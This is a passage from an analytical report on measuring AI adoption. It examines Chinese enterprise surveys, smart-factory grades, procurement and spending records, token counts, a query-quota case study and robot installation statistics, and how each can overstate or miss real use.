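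The definition of AI is broad. It covers methods such as machine vision, speech recognition and machine learning that use data to predict, recommend or decide. Its examples include chatbots, face recognition, machine translation, warehouse robots and drones that monitor production. A steel mill with a face-recognition gate and translation software could truthfully tick the boxes for image recognition, security and office work. It would then count as an adopter even if its furnace operators had never used AI.

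The box for production is more useful. One of its examples, the automatic rejection of defective parts, may well be genuine integration, but another is an "automated production line", which many factories had long before they had AI. Firms also don't report how often they use a system, what share of output passes through it or what would happen without it.

Firms also report their computers, IT staff and spending on information technology, which could help identify some careless or false answers about AI. If a plant ticks six AI technologies but reports no IT staff and almost no software spending, its answers are worth checking by phone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the staff count leaves out vendor technicians stationed at the plant, and the spending figure has no separate line for AI.

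China's Statistics Law requires firms to keep records that support their returns. A firm that files false or incomplete data faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan in serious cases. The maximum fine for a late return is 50,000 yuan. These penalties should discourage a firm from reporting an AI system it doesn't have, but they can do little about a loose definition. The form lists an automated line as an example of AI, so an inspector would struggle to prove that one didn't count.

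No grant depends directly on Form 109, so it may be less distorted than figures officials use to give awards. Campbell's comparison of the Chicago census with vote counts suggests the same. But firms may still worry about who reads their answers. The Beijing version limits use of the data to the statistical system and "relevant departments". A plant that has told another department it is a smart factory has a reason to keep its answers consistent, although the law also requires statisticians to protect commercial secrets.

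The Beijing version also states that the results are "not published for now". If the same is true nationally, the NBS holds a detailed count of what larger firms use AI for, while outsiders have to work with rates that lack a definition.

### Output from "intelligent" workshops

Form 110, which goes to firms in selected industries, comes closer to measuring depth of use. A manufacturer reports how many workshops or production lines it has, how many are "intelligent (digital)" and how much output those produce. In principle, these figures would give the share of output that comes from such workshops or lines.

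A workshop can qualify as intelligent without using AI. The definition lists digital twins (computer models of physical equipment), AI, 5G, blockchain, virtual reality, edge computing and simulation as examples of the technology an intelligent workshop uses. A production line with 5G sensors but no AI could therefore count, along with all of its output.

Firms may also estimate the output. A manufacturer can work it out from the products its intelligent workshops make, which is reasonable if each product comes from one workshop. The rules for other industries are much looser. A service company can estimate its revenue from digital technology using the share of its sales made online, the share of its staff or payroll in digital work, or the share of its costs that goes to digital investment. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 million yuan, makes 40% of its sales online, has 10% of its staff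 in digital work and puts 3% of its spending into digital investment. Under these rules, it could report 40 million, 10 million or 3 million yuan.

Statisticians in China are aware of the difficulty. Zhu, Geng (of the NBS's research institute) and He note in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that AI has no universally accepted definition. They plan to measure the companies that make AI first and add the industries that apply it "when conditions mature". Even for AI producers, their method starts with a broad search of companies' business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "database", "computer" and "cloud computing". Government departments then confirm which companies belong. Nobody has yet described a similar confirmation step for the firms that tick AI boxes on Form 109.

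### How factories earn a grade

MIIT and five other agencies launched a four-level scheme for smart factories in October 2024. By then an earlier programme had involved more than 10,000 manufacturers, according to Xinhua's *China to roll out gradient cultivation system for smart factories* (2024). By mid-2026 China had over 56,000 smart factories at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 at the excellence level and 15 at the leading level.

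The rules for 2025 are in 工业和信息化部's *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), a notice from MIIT and its partner agencies. AI becomes a numerical requirement only at the top two levels:

| Level | Who decides | AI requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The firm assesses itself, and some local governments check | None |
| Advanced | The province, or a centrally owned state company for its own plants | "Intelligent" applications in key scenarios, with no minimum share |
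| Excellence | National agencies, after a provincial nomination | AI in at least 20% of scenarios |
| Leading | National experts, who review documents and visit the plant | AI in at least 60% of scenarios |

A basic-level smart factory must collect its core data in real time, automate its key processes and manage production with software, all of which a plant can do without AI. The NDRC cites 56,000 smart factories as evidence of AI in industry, but fewer than one in 100 of them had to meet a numerical requirement for AI.

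The figure of over 70% for AI use at leading-level factories is also less impressive than it sounds, because a factory needs at least 60% to reach that level. MIIT's notice lists the share of scenarios with AI as a performance indicator but gives no formula for it. If a factory counts only the scenarios it has chosen to develop, one with ten scenarios could meet the 20% requirement by using AI in two of them, however little output those two affect. Some of the 15 factories may also still be working towards their goals, because MIIT allows a selected factory up to two years to meet them before a final inspection.

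Local checks on basic-level smart factories vary widely, so factories with the same title may not have faced the same scrutiny. Guangdong tells local offices to organise self-assessments on a national platform, according to 广东省工业和信息化厅's *关于组织开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025). Fujian also relies on self-assessment but tells local offices to review the results, according to 福建省工业和信息化厅's *关于组织开展2025年先进级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2025). In Anhui, city governments certify the factories, according to 中国电子报's *安徽梯度培育建设智能工厂* (2025). Shanghai's Jiading district goes further. Its *关于开展2025年度嘉定区基础级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2025) requires firms to apply, describe their scenarios in detail and accept an on-site assessment.

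Some of the growth in the count comes from renaming existing plants, which could enter the national count without installing anything new. In 2025 Chongqing reviewed the "digital workshops" and smart factories it had recognised since 2018. Under 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于开展2025年重庆市智能工厂梯度培育有关工作的通知* (2025), workshops that passed became basic-level smart factories, and the older smart factories became advanced-level ones. Anhui likewise told cities to draw on their earlier schemes.

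The Chongqing review also suggests where the key-scenario rate may come from. Firms rated themselves on two online platforms, one of which measures how well they combine information technology with industrial production. The research centre that published the 34.2% rate gave a national score of 67.1 on that measure in the same report. If its AI rate comes from this kind of platform, it summarises firms' self-assessments rather than a survey of randomly chosen firms.

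### Quotas, rewards and later checks

MIIT limits how many factories provinces can nominate for the higher grades. For the excellence level in 2025, the ten provinces with the most industrial output could each nominate up to 40, the next ten up to 30 and the rest up to 20. China's 31 provincial-level governments could therefore nominate at most 920 factories in total. The caps prevent any one province from nominating too many factories, but they also make the number of excellence-level factories a poor measure of growth in adoption, since it depends partly on how many nominations MIIT allows.

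Officials can also treat a cap as a quota to fill. A province with at least 20 excellence-level factories from 2024 could nominate three for the leading level, while one with fewer than ten could nominate only one. Officials who want a leading-level factory have a reason to use all their places. Provinces also compete directly on AI rates. 马 and 汪 reported from the convention in Anhui's capital that the research centre ranked Anhui fifth for its key-scenario rate and seventh for its manufacturers' use of large models.

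MIIT also encourages local governments to support graded factories, and Chongqing pays for a related title of its own. Its *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”若干政策* (2026) offers "future factories", including those that demonstrate AI, up to 10% of their investment, capped at 5 million yuan. A factory would have to invest at least 50 million yuan to get the full amount, so buying useless equipment for the grant would lose money. Describing an already planned upgrade as an AI project would cost far less, much as firms in the InnoCom programme reclassified ordinary expenses as R&D.

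Jiangsu's self-assessment makes this kind of relabelling easy. The province grades AI use in each scenario as entry-level, basic or advanced, and uses the results when it selects factories for the upper three grades. In *江苏省制造业领域人工智能技术场景应用自评测参考* (2026), the entry level for intelligent product design starts with computer-aided design software, which engineers have used for decades. Other scenarios are stricter. Factory planning, for example, has no entry level, and a firm needs AI algorithms and a digital twin to reach the basic level.

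Checks are strongest before a factory gets a high grade. National experts visit candidates for the leading level, and candidates for the excellence level must agree to site inspections. Applicants in Fujian sign a pledge that their documents are truthful. MIIT tells local authorities to supervise graded factories, but its notice sets no date for inspecting them again. Chongqing did send district officials to its older workshops to confirm that each firm still existed, had not changed its name and was still producing, but such a visit would not show whether the firm was using its AI systems.

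Chinese commentators have warned about formalism, the official term for going through the motions, but rarely in connection with these figures. Zhu Keli, the economist who expects mining and manufacturing to lead, told Xinhua that AI projects in education, healthcare and public governance should avoid jumping on the bandwagon or putting concepts before results, but did not extend the warning to factories. In Economic Daily, An Yun of the Saizhi Industry Research Institute cautioned that having many places to apply AI doesn't necessarily make a country more innovative. Neither questioned the accuracy of the adoption rates.

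### Inflated answers or different questions

The official figures can differ widely without anyone having lied, because the rates fall as the requirement becomes stricter, from 89.6% for digital upgrades to about a third for any AI and 10.6% for large models. The number of smart factories falls in the same way, from 56,000 to 15. A government that wanted to exaggerate its success could have published a much higher figure for large models, which are the easiest kind of AI for a firm to try. A rise of 5.5 points in a year isn't suspiciously fast either, given that Finland's rate rose by 14.

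There is also some evidence of real benefits. The NBS's survey team in Hefei, a centre of China's AI industry, studied 200 local manufacturers. *智赋制造 提质升级* (魏, 2026) reports that 44.0% had reduced costs through AI, by an average of 7.1%. One of them, a fibre maker, uses machine vision to find impurities and rough edges in its product. Asking firms about savings is also a better test of whether they have genuinely integrated AI than asking whether they use it.

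The Hefei result needs some caution because the manufacturers reported their own savings. They are also not typical, since the city spent 2.17 billion yuan on AI support between 2021 and 2025. The percentages may also leave out some of the 200 firms surveyed. The survey found that 33.7% of firms had AI innovations of their own, but no whole number of firms out of 200 gives that figure. A base of 166 firms would fit both this percentage and the 44.0% that reported savings. If the other 34 firms had no savings, the share of the full sample that saved money would be 36.5%.

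Even if the official figures differ because they measure different things, each could still be inflated. Suppose that 31% of above-scale manufacturers report using AI, and that 95% of those that actually use it say so. If 10% of the firms that don't use AI also report using it, the true adoption rate is 25%. If 20% do, the true rate is 15%. A change in reporting could also explain the recent growth. If the key-scenario rate is a share of firms, and a quarter of them have actually integrated AI, the whole 5.5-point increase could come from a rise of about seven points in the share of the remaining firms that falsely report it.

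Different definitions therefore explain most of the gap between 80% and 10.6%, while overstatement is a more serious concern within each rate. The firm rate and the key-scenario rate probably overstate real integration, because firms can meet both with minor uses and may have assessed themselves. The 10.6% figure is harder to inflate by relabelling old automation, but it leaves out the machine vision and control systems that matter most on a production line. The 80% figure is too vague to use in a forecast.

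The authorities already hold data that could settle much of this. In Jiangsu, a firm needs a self-assessed score of at least 60 to go on to the basic-level evaluation, 70 for the advanced level and 80 for the excellence level, according to *江苏省智能工厂梯度建设典型场景企业自评价参考* (2026). If firms exaggerate their answers, their scores should bunch just above these thresholds, as R&D spending did under InnoCom. An unusually large number of excellence-level factories with AI in just over 20% of their scenarios would also suggest exaggeration.

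As another test, a researcher could compare the share of each province's firms that report AI on Form 109 with the province's key-scenario rate, which the research centre uses to rank provinces. If the gap were widest where officials offer the largest rewards, inflated reporting would be the likely explanation. A similar gap everywhere would suggest that the two sources count different things. The form's production box would be even more useful, because it would show how many of China's larger manufacturers report AI on the factory floor rather than only at the gate or in the office.

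## Procurement, spending and usage records

Form 109 relies on what firms report about themselves. Buying and running AI also creates records that serve other purposes, such as contracts, invoices and the server logs providers use to calculate charges. These records are harder to fake than an answer on a form because someone outside the firm usually holds a copy. But each covers only some of the steps between wanting AI and using it in production.

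| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | A buyer has published terms for a purchase | Whether anyone wins the contract |
| Contract | Buyer and supplier have agreed a price and delivery terms | Whether the system arrives and works |
| Acceptance report | The system passed a test | Whether staff use it afterwards |
| Payment | Money changed hands | Whether production changed |
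| Renewal | The buyer paid again | Whether it did so from need, habit or pressure |
| Usage log | A person or a program ran the software | Whether the results affected output |

### What tenders and contracts contain

A tender notice describes what a buyer wants and who may bid. In early 2026, for example, Shanghai's Minhang district invited bids for a platform to support applications of large models. Companies had six days in February to register online. Bidders needed a business licence, no serious legal violations in the past three years and no entry on official blacklists of defaulters and tax offenders. These conditions help to exclude dishonest suppliers, but they don't show that district staff will use the platform.

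A contract adds a supplier, a price and delivery terms. 上海市浦东新区大数据中心's *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同* is for cloud computing rather than AI, but it shows how much detail a Chinese public contract can contain. The district data centre agreed to pay China Mobile's Shanghai subsidiary 50.7 million yuan for a system, including design, equipment, installation and after-sales service. The service lasts one year from delivery, and China Mobile must complete a trial run and pass an acceptance check before handing the system over. Quantities and individual prices are in separate documents, which a researcher would need to work out how much of the money went on connecting the system to existing ones.

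A government can sign a contract well before anyone uses the software. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, a 2024 study of city employees, found that cities had to sign contracts before they could access AI systems behind vendors' paywalls. The date on such a contract is therefore the earliest that paid use could begin. One city's contract entitled it to only five support calls, which is few for staff trying to build the software into their work. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) similarly treats procurement records as better evidence of which models a government has licensed than of which offices use them routinely.

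### Turning contracts into data

Researchers can still learn a lot from contracts if they collect enough of them. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, built a dataset of Chinese government purchases from makers of facial-recognition AI:

1. They extracted 2,997,105 contracts from a Ministry of Finance database. Government bodies at all levels had issued them between 2013 and 2019. Each record gives the good or service, the date, the value and the winning bid, and some include the losing bids.
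2. They listed 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, using two company databases and checking the firms' descriptions and products by hand.
3. They matched the contracts to the list and found 28,023 that involved at least one of these firms. Only 1,095 of the firms had won any.
4. For police contracts, they estimated how much video the supplier could get access to. They did this by counting the high-resolution cameras that governments in the area had already bought, per resident.

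Beraja and co-authors studied whether access to government data helps firms develop commercial products. Over three years, suppliers with contracts in areas with many cameras released about two more commercial software products than suppliers with contracts elsewhere. This also suggests that many of the contracts involved real work, because the number of cameras should have made little difference to suppliers that took the money and delivered nothing. But the result is an average, so it can't show which contracts were genuine.

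When contracts are matched by supplier, nobody can get into the dataset by adding "AI" to a contract's title. But this method can both overcount and undercount AI purchases. The list of suppliers includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so an order for ordinary cameras could count as a purchase of AI. And if a telecoms company wins a contract and pays an AI firm to do part of the work, the AI firm's name might not appear.

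Keyword searches have different weaknesses. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes how analysts at Bloomberg Government, a data service, identified US federal spending on AI using official product codes and more than 100 keywords and acronyms. This method can find AI projects by unknown suppliers, but its results can change with fashions in wording, as keyword counts of company reports can. A forecaster could use both methods and read a sample of the contracts that only one of them finds.

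The dataset that Beraja and co-authors built ends in 2019 and covers government bodies, so it can't show what China's state-owned mines, power companies and manufacturers buy now. To extend the method, a forecaster would collect the state firms' own tender notices and match the winners to a list of companies that supply mine automation, power-line inspection and industrial vision. The forecaster would also need to count all of the firms' tenders to calculate the share that are for AI. Suppose a coal group issues 10,000 tenders in one year, 100 of them for AI, and 12,000 the next year, 240 of them for AI. The number of AI tenders has grown by 140%, but they make up only 2% of the total. If most of the 240 went to companies that previously sold the group control systems, a likely explanation for the growth would be that similar products had been relabelled as AI.

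State firms also buy under political pressure. In February 2026, Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies, said they should be key providers of computing infrastructure for AI and should promote AI across industries, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). If a state telecoms company sells an AI platform to a state mine, the contract helps both firms do what Zhang asked, whether or not the mine needs the platform. A rise in such contracts is therefore good evidence that firms are following instructions, but weaker evidence that AI is useful in mines.

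### Signs that a project is more than display

Records made after a purchase help to separate working systems from those bought for display, and renewals are often the easiest to find. Suppose that 40 of 100 AI projects are genuine and 60 are for display, and that firms renew 85% of the genuine projects and 20% of the display projects. Of the 46 renewals, 34 (74%) would be genuine. But if officials started to check whether firms had kept their AI, and firms responded by renewing 60% of the display projects, only 49% of renewals would be genuine. Firms can also renew because leaving a supplier is expensive.

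To calculate a renewal rate, a forecaster has to follow a fixed group of buyers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service and as a user if it pays during a given period, so the number of adopters can never fall. If 100 mines bought an AI system in 2025, and in 2026 45 of them stopped paying and 20 others started, there would be 120 adopters but only 75 users. The forecaster should also leave out contracts that have not yet come up for renewal.

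Spending after the purchase reveals even more about whether a system is in use. A showpiece needs only a screen and a software licence, but a system that runs a conveyor also needs sensors, links to the conveyor's controls, staff training and repairs. If a power company pays 10 million yuan for an AI inspection platform and then spends nothing on maintenance for two years, the platform is probably idle unless the original contract covered maintenance. A second order to connect the platform to more substations would be better evidence of use than a press release about the first order.

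Acceptance tests vary widely in how much use they require. A supplier could meet the condition "the platform runs without failure for 30 days" with software that nobody uses. It could meet "driverless trucks move 8,000 tonnes a day for 30 days" only by moving the ore, though the mine could go back to human drivers after the test.

Payment by result avoids this problem because the system is tested for as long as the contract runs. If a mine pays its haulage supplier for each tonne that driverless trucks carry, the invoices are a running record of production. Few buyers would pay for tonnes that never arrived, unless the supplier secretly returned the money. Payment by result is harder to arrange for a scheduling system, because the buyer and supplier would have to agree on how much the plant would have produced without it.

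All these tests work best when the buyer spends its own money and doesn't belong to the same group as the supplier. Shanghai has written the second condition into a subsidy. Under 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), firms can claim "token vouchers" towards the cost of using other companies' large models, but only on cloud platforms they aren't affiliated with. The rule makes it harder for a corporate group to bill itself and collect the subsidy, but a firm can still run worthless queries at the city's expense. Model suppliers, which profit from higher use, can also apply on their customers' behalf.

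### The Ramp AI Index

The best-known measure of AI spending comes from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for US businesses. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service through Ramp. To identify these payments, it uses the seller's name and the individual items on receipts and bills. It also uses its own models to predict each customer's industry. Ramp (2026) covers more than 85,000 US businesses and gives these rates for September:

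| Sector | Businesses paying for AI |
|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Health care | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |
| All businesses on Ramp | 55.9% |

The overall rate in Ramp's index rose to 56.8% in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used the September figure to report that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. That overstates the finding, because the index covers only Ramp's customers. The Census Bureau's survey of US firms put AI use at 24.6% in early October, less than half of Ramp's rate.

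The Census Bureau's old question about producing goods and services can't fully explain the gap, because the gap is still large under the Bureau's broader wording. Ramp (2025) blamed the old question when it launched the index.

Ramp's customer base probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Ramp describes its customers as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average US business, and notes that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer. Size alone can't account for the gap, because the rate among Ramp's small businesses is 50%. Software start-ups can't account for it either, because they make up less than a tenth of active customers, while manufacturing and construction are among the largest groups. The more likely cause is that firms that choose a new kind of payment software, whatever their industry, are also more likely to try a chatbot.

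Ramp argues that its customers show where other businesses are heading. This may be true of chatbots, which any firm can buy. It is less certain for a small foundry that has no data on its furnaces and no staff to connect them to software. A forecaster could test the argument by checking whether the Census rate for each industry reaches the level Ramp recorded a year or two before.

A single payment also gives little indication of how heavily a business uses AI. Among businesses that pay for AI, the median spent $15.70 per employee in September. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $9,568 per employee that month. At $15.70 per employee, a manufacturer with 200 employees would spend $3,140 a month. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* compared an earlier median, $11.38, to the price of one seat on a business chatbot subscription.

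Total spending is a poor guide to the typical business. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses, mostly in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If they spent a quarter more, the total would rise by 20%, as much as if the other 99% doubled their spending. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, largely because they use AI to write code. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

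### What payment records miss

Payment data can reveal purchases that nobody would report in a survey. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, describes a case in which employees spent $120,000 a year on AI with their company cards, and none of that spending appeared on the AI providers' dashboards. Ramp's data misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and in *Business AI adoption flatlines* the company acknowledges that it probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini models free with their office software. Better detection of payments for Google's models once raised their measured adoption from between 1% and 2% to about 4%, so some of the growth in a series like this can come from changes in method.

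Spending can also understate access when prices are low. In August 2025 the US government licensed chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for its agencies. Costa puts the fees at $1, $1 and $0.47 per agency. A forecaster who judged adoption by spending would see almost none, even though the deals gave a huge workforce access to the chatbots.

Spending data may miss AI that is built into factory machines. Ramp's definition of AI spending covers models, subscriptions, tokens and the interfaces through which software calls a model, but it doesn't obviously cover a packaging machine with a built-in inspection camera. A factory may pay an equipment maker for the whole machine, and the invoice may not mention AI. Sales and installation records for robots and other machines are a better source for these purchases.

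The 60.9% for manufacturing therefore includes a factory whose only AI is a $20 subscription in the marketing department, but leaves out one where AI cameras reject bad parts if the cameras came with the production line. Yu and colleagues found little AI in production in the annual reports of large industrial companies, so most of the manufacturers that pay for AI in Ramp's data are probably using it in the office.

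When prices fall, spending records understate growth in AI use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) estimated that the average price of a million tokens, the units of text or data in which providers bill for large models, had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68. In the week to 23 October, businesses that track their tokens through Ramp used 37.1% more of them than in the same week a month earlier, but spent only 8.9% more.

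### China's daily token count

Token counts avoid the problem of prices, and Chinese officials now cite them as a measure of AI's growth. The published figures have risen extraordinarily fast:

| Date | Tokens processed per day in China |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion |

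Officials gave the 2025 figures at a technology summit, which the Fujian provincial government (2026) covered on its website. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports the earliest figure, which came from a deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. TechNode later reported the June figure and noted that it measures how much models process, not how many people use them.

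In mid-November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion" tokens a day as the latest figure. It didn't specify whether the count covers both users' input and models' output, or whether it includes models that firms run on their own servers. The count rose by 40% between December and March and then by more than 250% between March and June. New AI agents could explain the acceleration, but so could wider coverage. Official rules for counting are also unfinished. On 20 November, Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, 每日经济新闻 reported.

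The number of users has grown far more slowly than the number of tokens. Global Times reported that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year earlier. Daily tokens grew roughly a hundredfold over the same period, so tokens per user rose about 40 times. With 700 million users, 500 trillion tokens a day would be more than 700,000 per user. Nobody reads that much text in a day, so many of those tokens must come from software processing material that no person sees.

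### Why tokens can rise without adoption

Models can use more tokens to do the same job. Costa attributes token use to the length of prompts, the amount of reasoning and the number of steps an agent takes, rather than to the number of employees. If 100 firms each ask a model 1,000 questions a day, and the model uses 2,000 tokens per question, they use 200 million tokens a day. If a new model reasons at greater length and uses 10,000 tokens per question, the same firms asking the same questions use 1 billion tokens a day.

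Agents increase the token count further because they reread their earlier work. Suppose a model reads a 5,000-token document and writes a 1,000-token answer, 6,000 tokens in total. An agent given the same document takes 20 steps, and at each step it reads everything so far and adds 1,000 tokens. It reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 24,000 at the last. Over all 20 steps it reads 290,000 tokens and writes 20,000. The total of 310,000 is about 50 times as much as for the single answer. The agent may do a better job, but the number of users and documents is the same.

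Physical production can use AI without adding to the token count. A small vision model running on a computer beside a bottling line can check 50,000 bottles a day without using any billable tokens. A driverless truck can likewise process its camera images on board. Most of the AI that Chinese manufacturers report does not use large models, so token records would probably miss much of the AI in the country's factories. They would also give heavy weight to a software company whose agents write code all day.

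Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business token use on Ramp follows the working week. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes from this pattern that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

Sunday's low share of tokens, 6.3%, is better evidence against round-the-clock processes, such as those in a steelworks or a power station, than against autonomy in general. Use that ran evenly around the clock would put one-seventh of its tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Even if employees used no AI on Sundays, continuous use could account for at most 44% of all tokens (6.3 ÷ 14.3). It probably accounts for much less, since some people do work on Sundays. But an agent that answers customers' emails may work without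 supervision and still handle less at weekends because fewer customers write. A forecaster with token records for Chinese industrial firms could apply the same test to plants that never close.

AI companies know which customers use their models and could break usage down by industry. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on the company's own business data and reports rapid growth across industries. Such data show actual use, unlike survey answers, but OpenAI sells the product and chooses what to publish. Growth rates can also be high in an industry that started from almost nothing. Breaking usage down by industry also doesn't show what a customer's employees do with the model. If a cement company's lawyers use a chatbot to check contracts, their tokens count as use by the cement industry.

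### A quota of 200 queries a month

Usage logs can also be inflated, as a case study from the University of Hong Kong shows. Gong, Li and Pu studied a Chinese maker of heart devices that they call MedTech. It had revenue of about 6 billion yuan in 2024 and nearly 9,000 employees, including more than 3,500 in production, 2,000 in sales and 1,000 in engineering.

MedTech built an AI assistant from DeepSeek's models and its own technical documents, customer service records and regulatory files. The assistant produced market research reports in minutes instead of days, and the emails it helped write raised customers' response rate from 30% to 55%. Yet most employees ignored it, and the typical number of queries per month was close to zero.

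On 31 March 2025, the chief executive's office ordered all employees outside the production line to make at least 200 "effective" queries a month. The company checked the server logs. Anyone who made fewer than 180 would get a formal warning the first time and be fined 200 yuan for repeated failure.

Use rose quickly, but the logs showed that many employees were making queries to meet the quota. A large share made exactly 200 queries, even though 180 would have been enough to avoid a warning. Use stayed low early in the month and surged in the last few days, and some employees asked the same question repeatedly. If the assistant had been helping with daily work, use would have been steadier, with some people making far more than 200 queries and others far fewer.

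Employees complained about the time this took, and in July the company cut the quota to 100. The cluster of employees at 200 then moved to 100, which is strong evidence that the quota caused the cluster. The end-of-month rush shrank. Total queries fell, but a smaller share were repeats and more concerned actual work. Someone who tracked only the total would have concluded that adoption was declining and missed the improvement in the quality of use.

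Gong and colleagues also compared some sales staff's queries with their performance. Those who made more queries in total tended to sell less, while those who made more work-related queries tended to sell more. Gong and colleagues conclude that padding took time away from selling and that the assistant is valuable when people use it properly. Both claims are plausible, but the correlations don't prove them. Salespeople with few customers may have had more time to fill the quota, and the best salespeople may simply ask better questions. An experiment that randomly assigned quotas to some teams and not others would have given a clearer answer.

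The reports about Amazon's leaderboard suggest that padding can happen without a fine. Padding at either company would look like real growth in a provider's token count, since the provider processes pointless and useful queries the same way.

How queries are distributed across workers and days is much more informative than the total. Two firms might each have 100 office workers and 20,000 queries a month. At one, each worker makes 200 queries, mostly in the last three days of the month. At the other, 30 workers make nearly all the queries and spread them over every working day. The share of workers using AI is 100% at the first firm and about 30% at the second, but losing the AI is far more likely to disrupt work at the second. A forecaster who can't obtain individual logs could still ask for the share of queries made in the last few days of each month.

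MedTech's quota also exempted production-line workers. Its logs could therefore have shown nearly every eligible employee using AI even if nobody who made the company's physical products had used it.

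## Sales and installation of robots and other equipment

Equipment records can capture AI built into machines, which software spending often misses. But sales figures may include robots that firms haven't installed yet, and even robots that run all day may not use AI. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many machines firms have installed, how many of those use AI, and for how many hours they use it.

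### What robot statistics count

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard figures. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in operation to 5 million. China accounted for 59% of the robots installed that year.

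| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

The last column shows robot density, which Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reported from IFR's data. The installations are concentrated in a few kinds of factory. The breakdown in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) implies that the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries accounted for 72% of the robots installed in China, so the figures contain little about mines, farms or building sites.

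According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), IFR aims to count installations at customers' sites but also accepts shipment figures, because often only these are available. A shipped robot may still be in transit, in storage or with an integrator, a company that builds robots into production lines. Normal delays have little effect on annual totals. If a tenth of each year's Chinese total were installed a year late, the 2025 figure would fall from 354,000 to about 348,000. The error would be larger if distributors began stockpiling robots that nobody had ordered.

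The number of robots in operation is an estimate. Japan's robot association calculates its own figure, but for other countries IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot works for exactly that long. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years, while Müller expects low-cost robots to last less than five. For a country that installs 10,000 robots a year, IFR's method gives a stock of 120,000. The true stock would be 150,000 if robots lasted 15 years and 50,000 if they lasted five.

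China's estimate is less sensitive to the assumed service life because its robots are fairly new. According to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), the stock doubled within three years to 2,027,000 in 2024. Most would still be in the stock even if each robot lasted only five years. But the formula counts a robot for 12 years even if its factory closes after two, so the estimate wouldn't fall if many robots sat idle.

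IFR's Chinese figures also depend more on Chinese suppliers than they used to. The Robot Report put domestic makers' share of the market at 57% in 2024, up from about 28% over the previous decade. China's robot association supplies IFR with data on these makers, but Müller notes that it can legally report only on its members. A new maker outside the association could be missing from the figures unless it reports to IFR directly.

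### Why robot density can mislead

In November 2024, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third in the world, behind South Korea and Singapore, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the newsletter writer ameliakmichael worked backwards from that figure and found that IFR had assumed about 37 million manufacturing employees. This was close to an official count that left out private and rural companies. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, which would give a density of 167.

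IFR then switched to updated labour data. Its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China 166 robots per 10,000 people employed in 2024 and ranks it 22nd. The close match with 167 is partly a coincidence, since the two figures are for different years. Dividing China's 2024 robot stock by this density gives a workforce of about 122 million, roughly the 105 million employees plus the 18 million self-employed manufacturing workers in the census.

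The correction also distorted the world trend in IFR's successive press releases. They reported a record global average of 162 for 2023, 132 for 2024 and a "new peak" of 152 for 2025, which together show a fall and a recovery that never happened. South Korea's density likewise fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when the country installed 30,000 robots. Revised employment data are a more likely cause than the removal of robots, because Müller warns that these data arrive late and often need revising.

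Density describes robots accumulated over 12 years, so it can also be a poor guide to current investment. The United States has a much higher density than China, but the two countries appear to have installed new robots at about the same rate per worker in 2025. US factories installed about 30 per 10,000 workers, if the manufacturing workforce is still about 12.9 million, as IFR's 2023 figures implied. Chinese factories installed about 29 per 10,000, and China leads in total installations because its manufacturing workforce is much larger, at 122 million.

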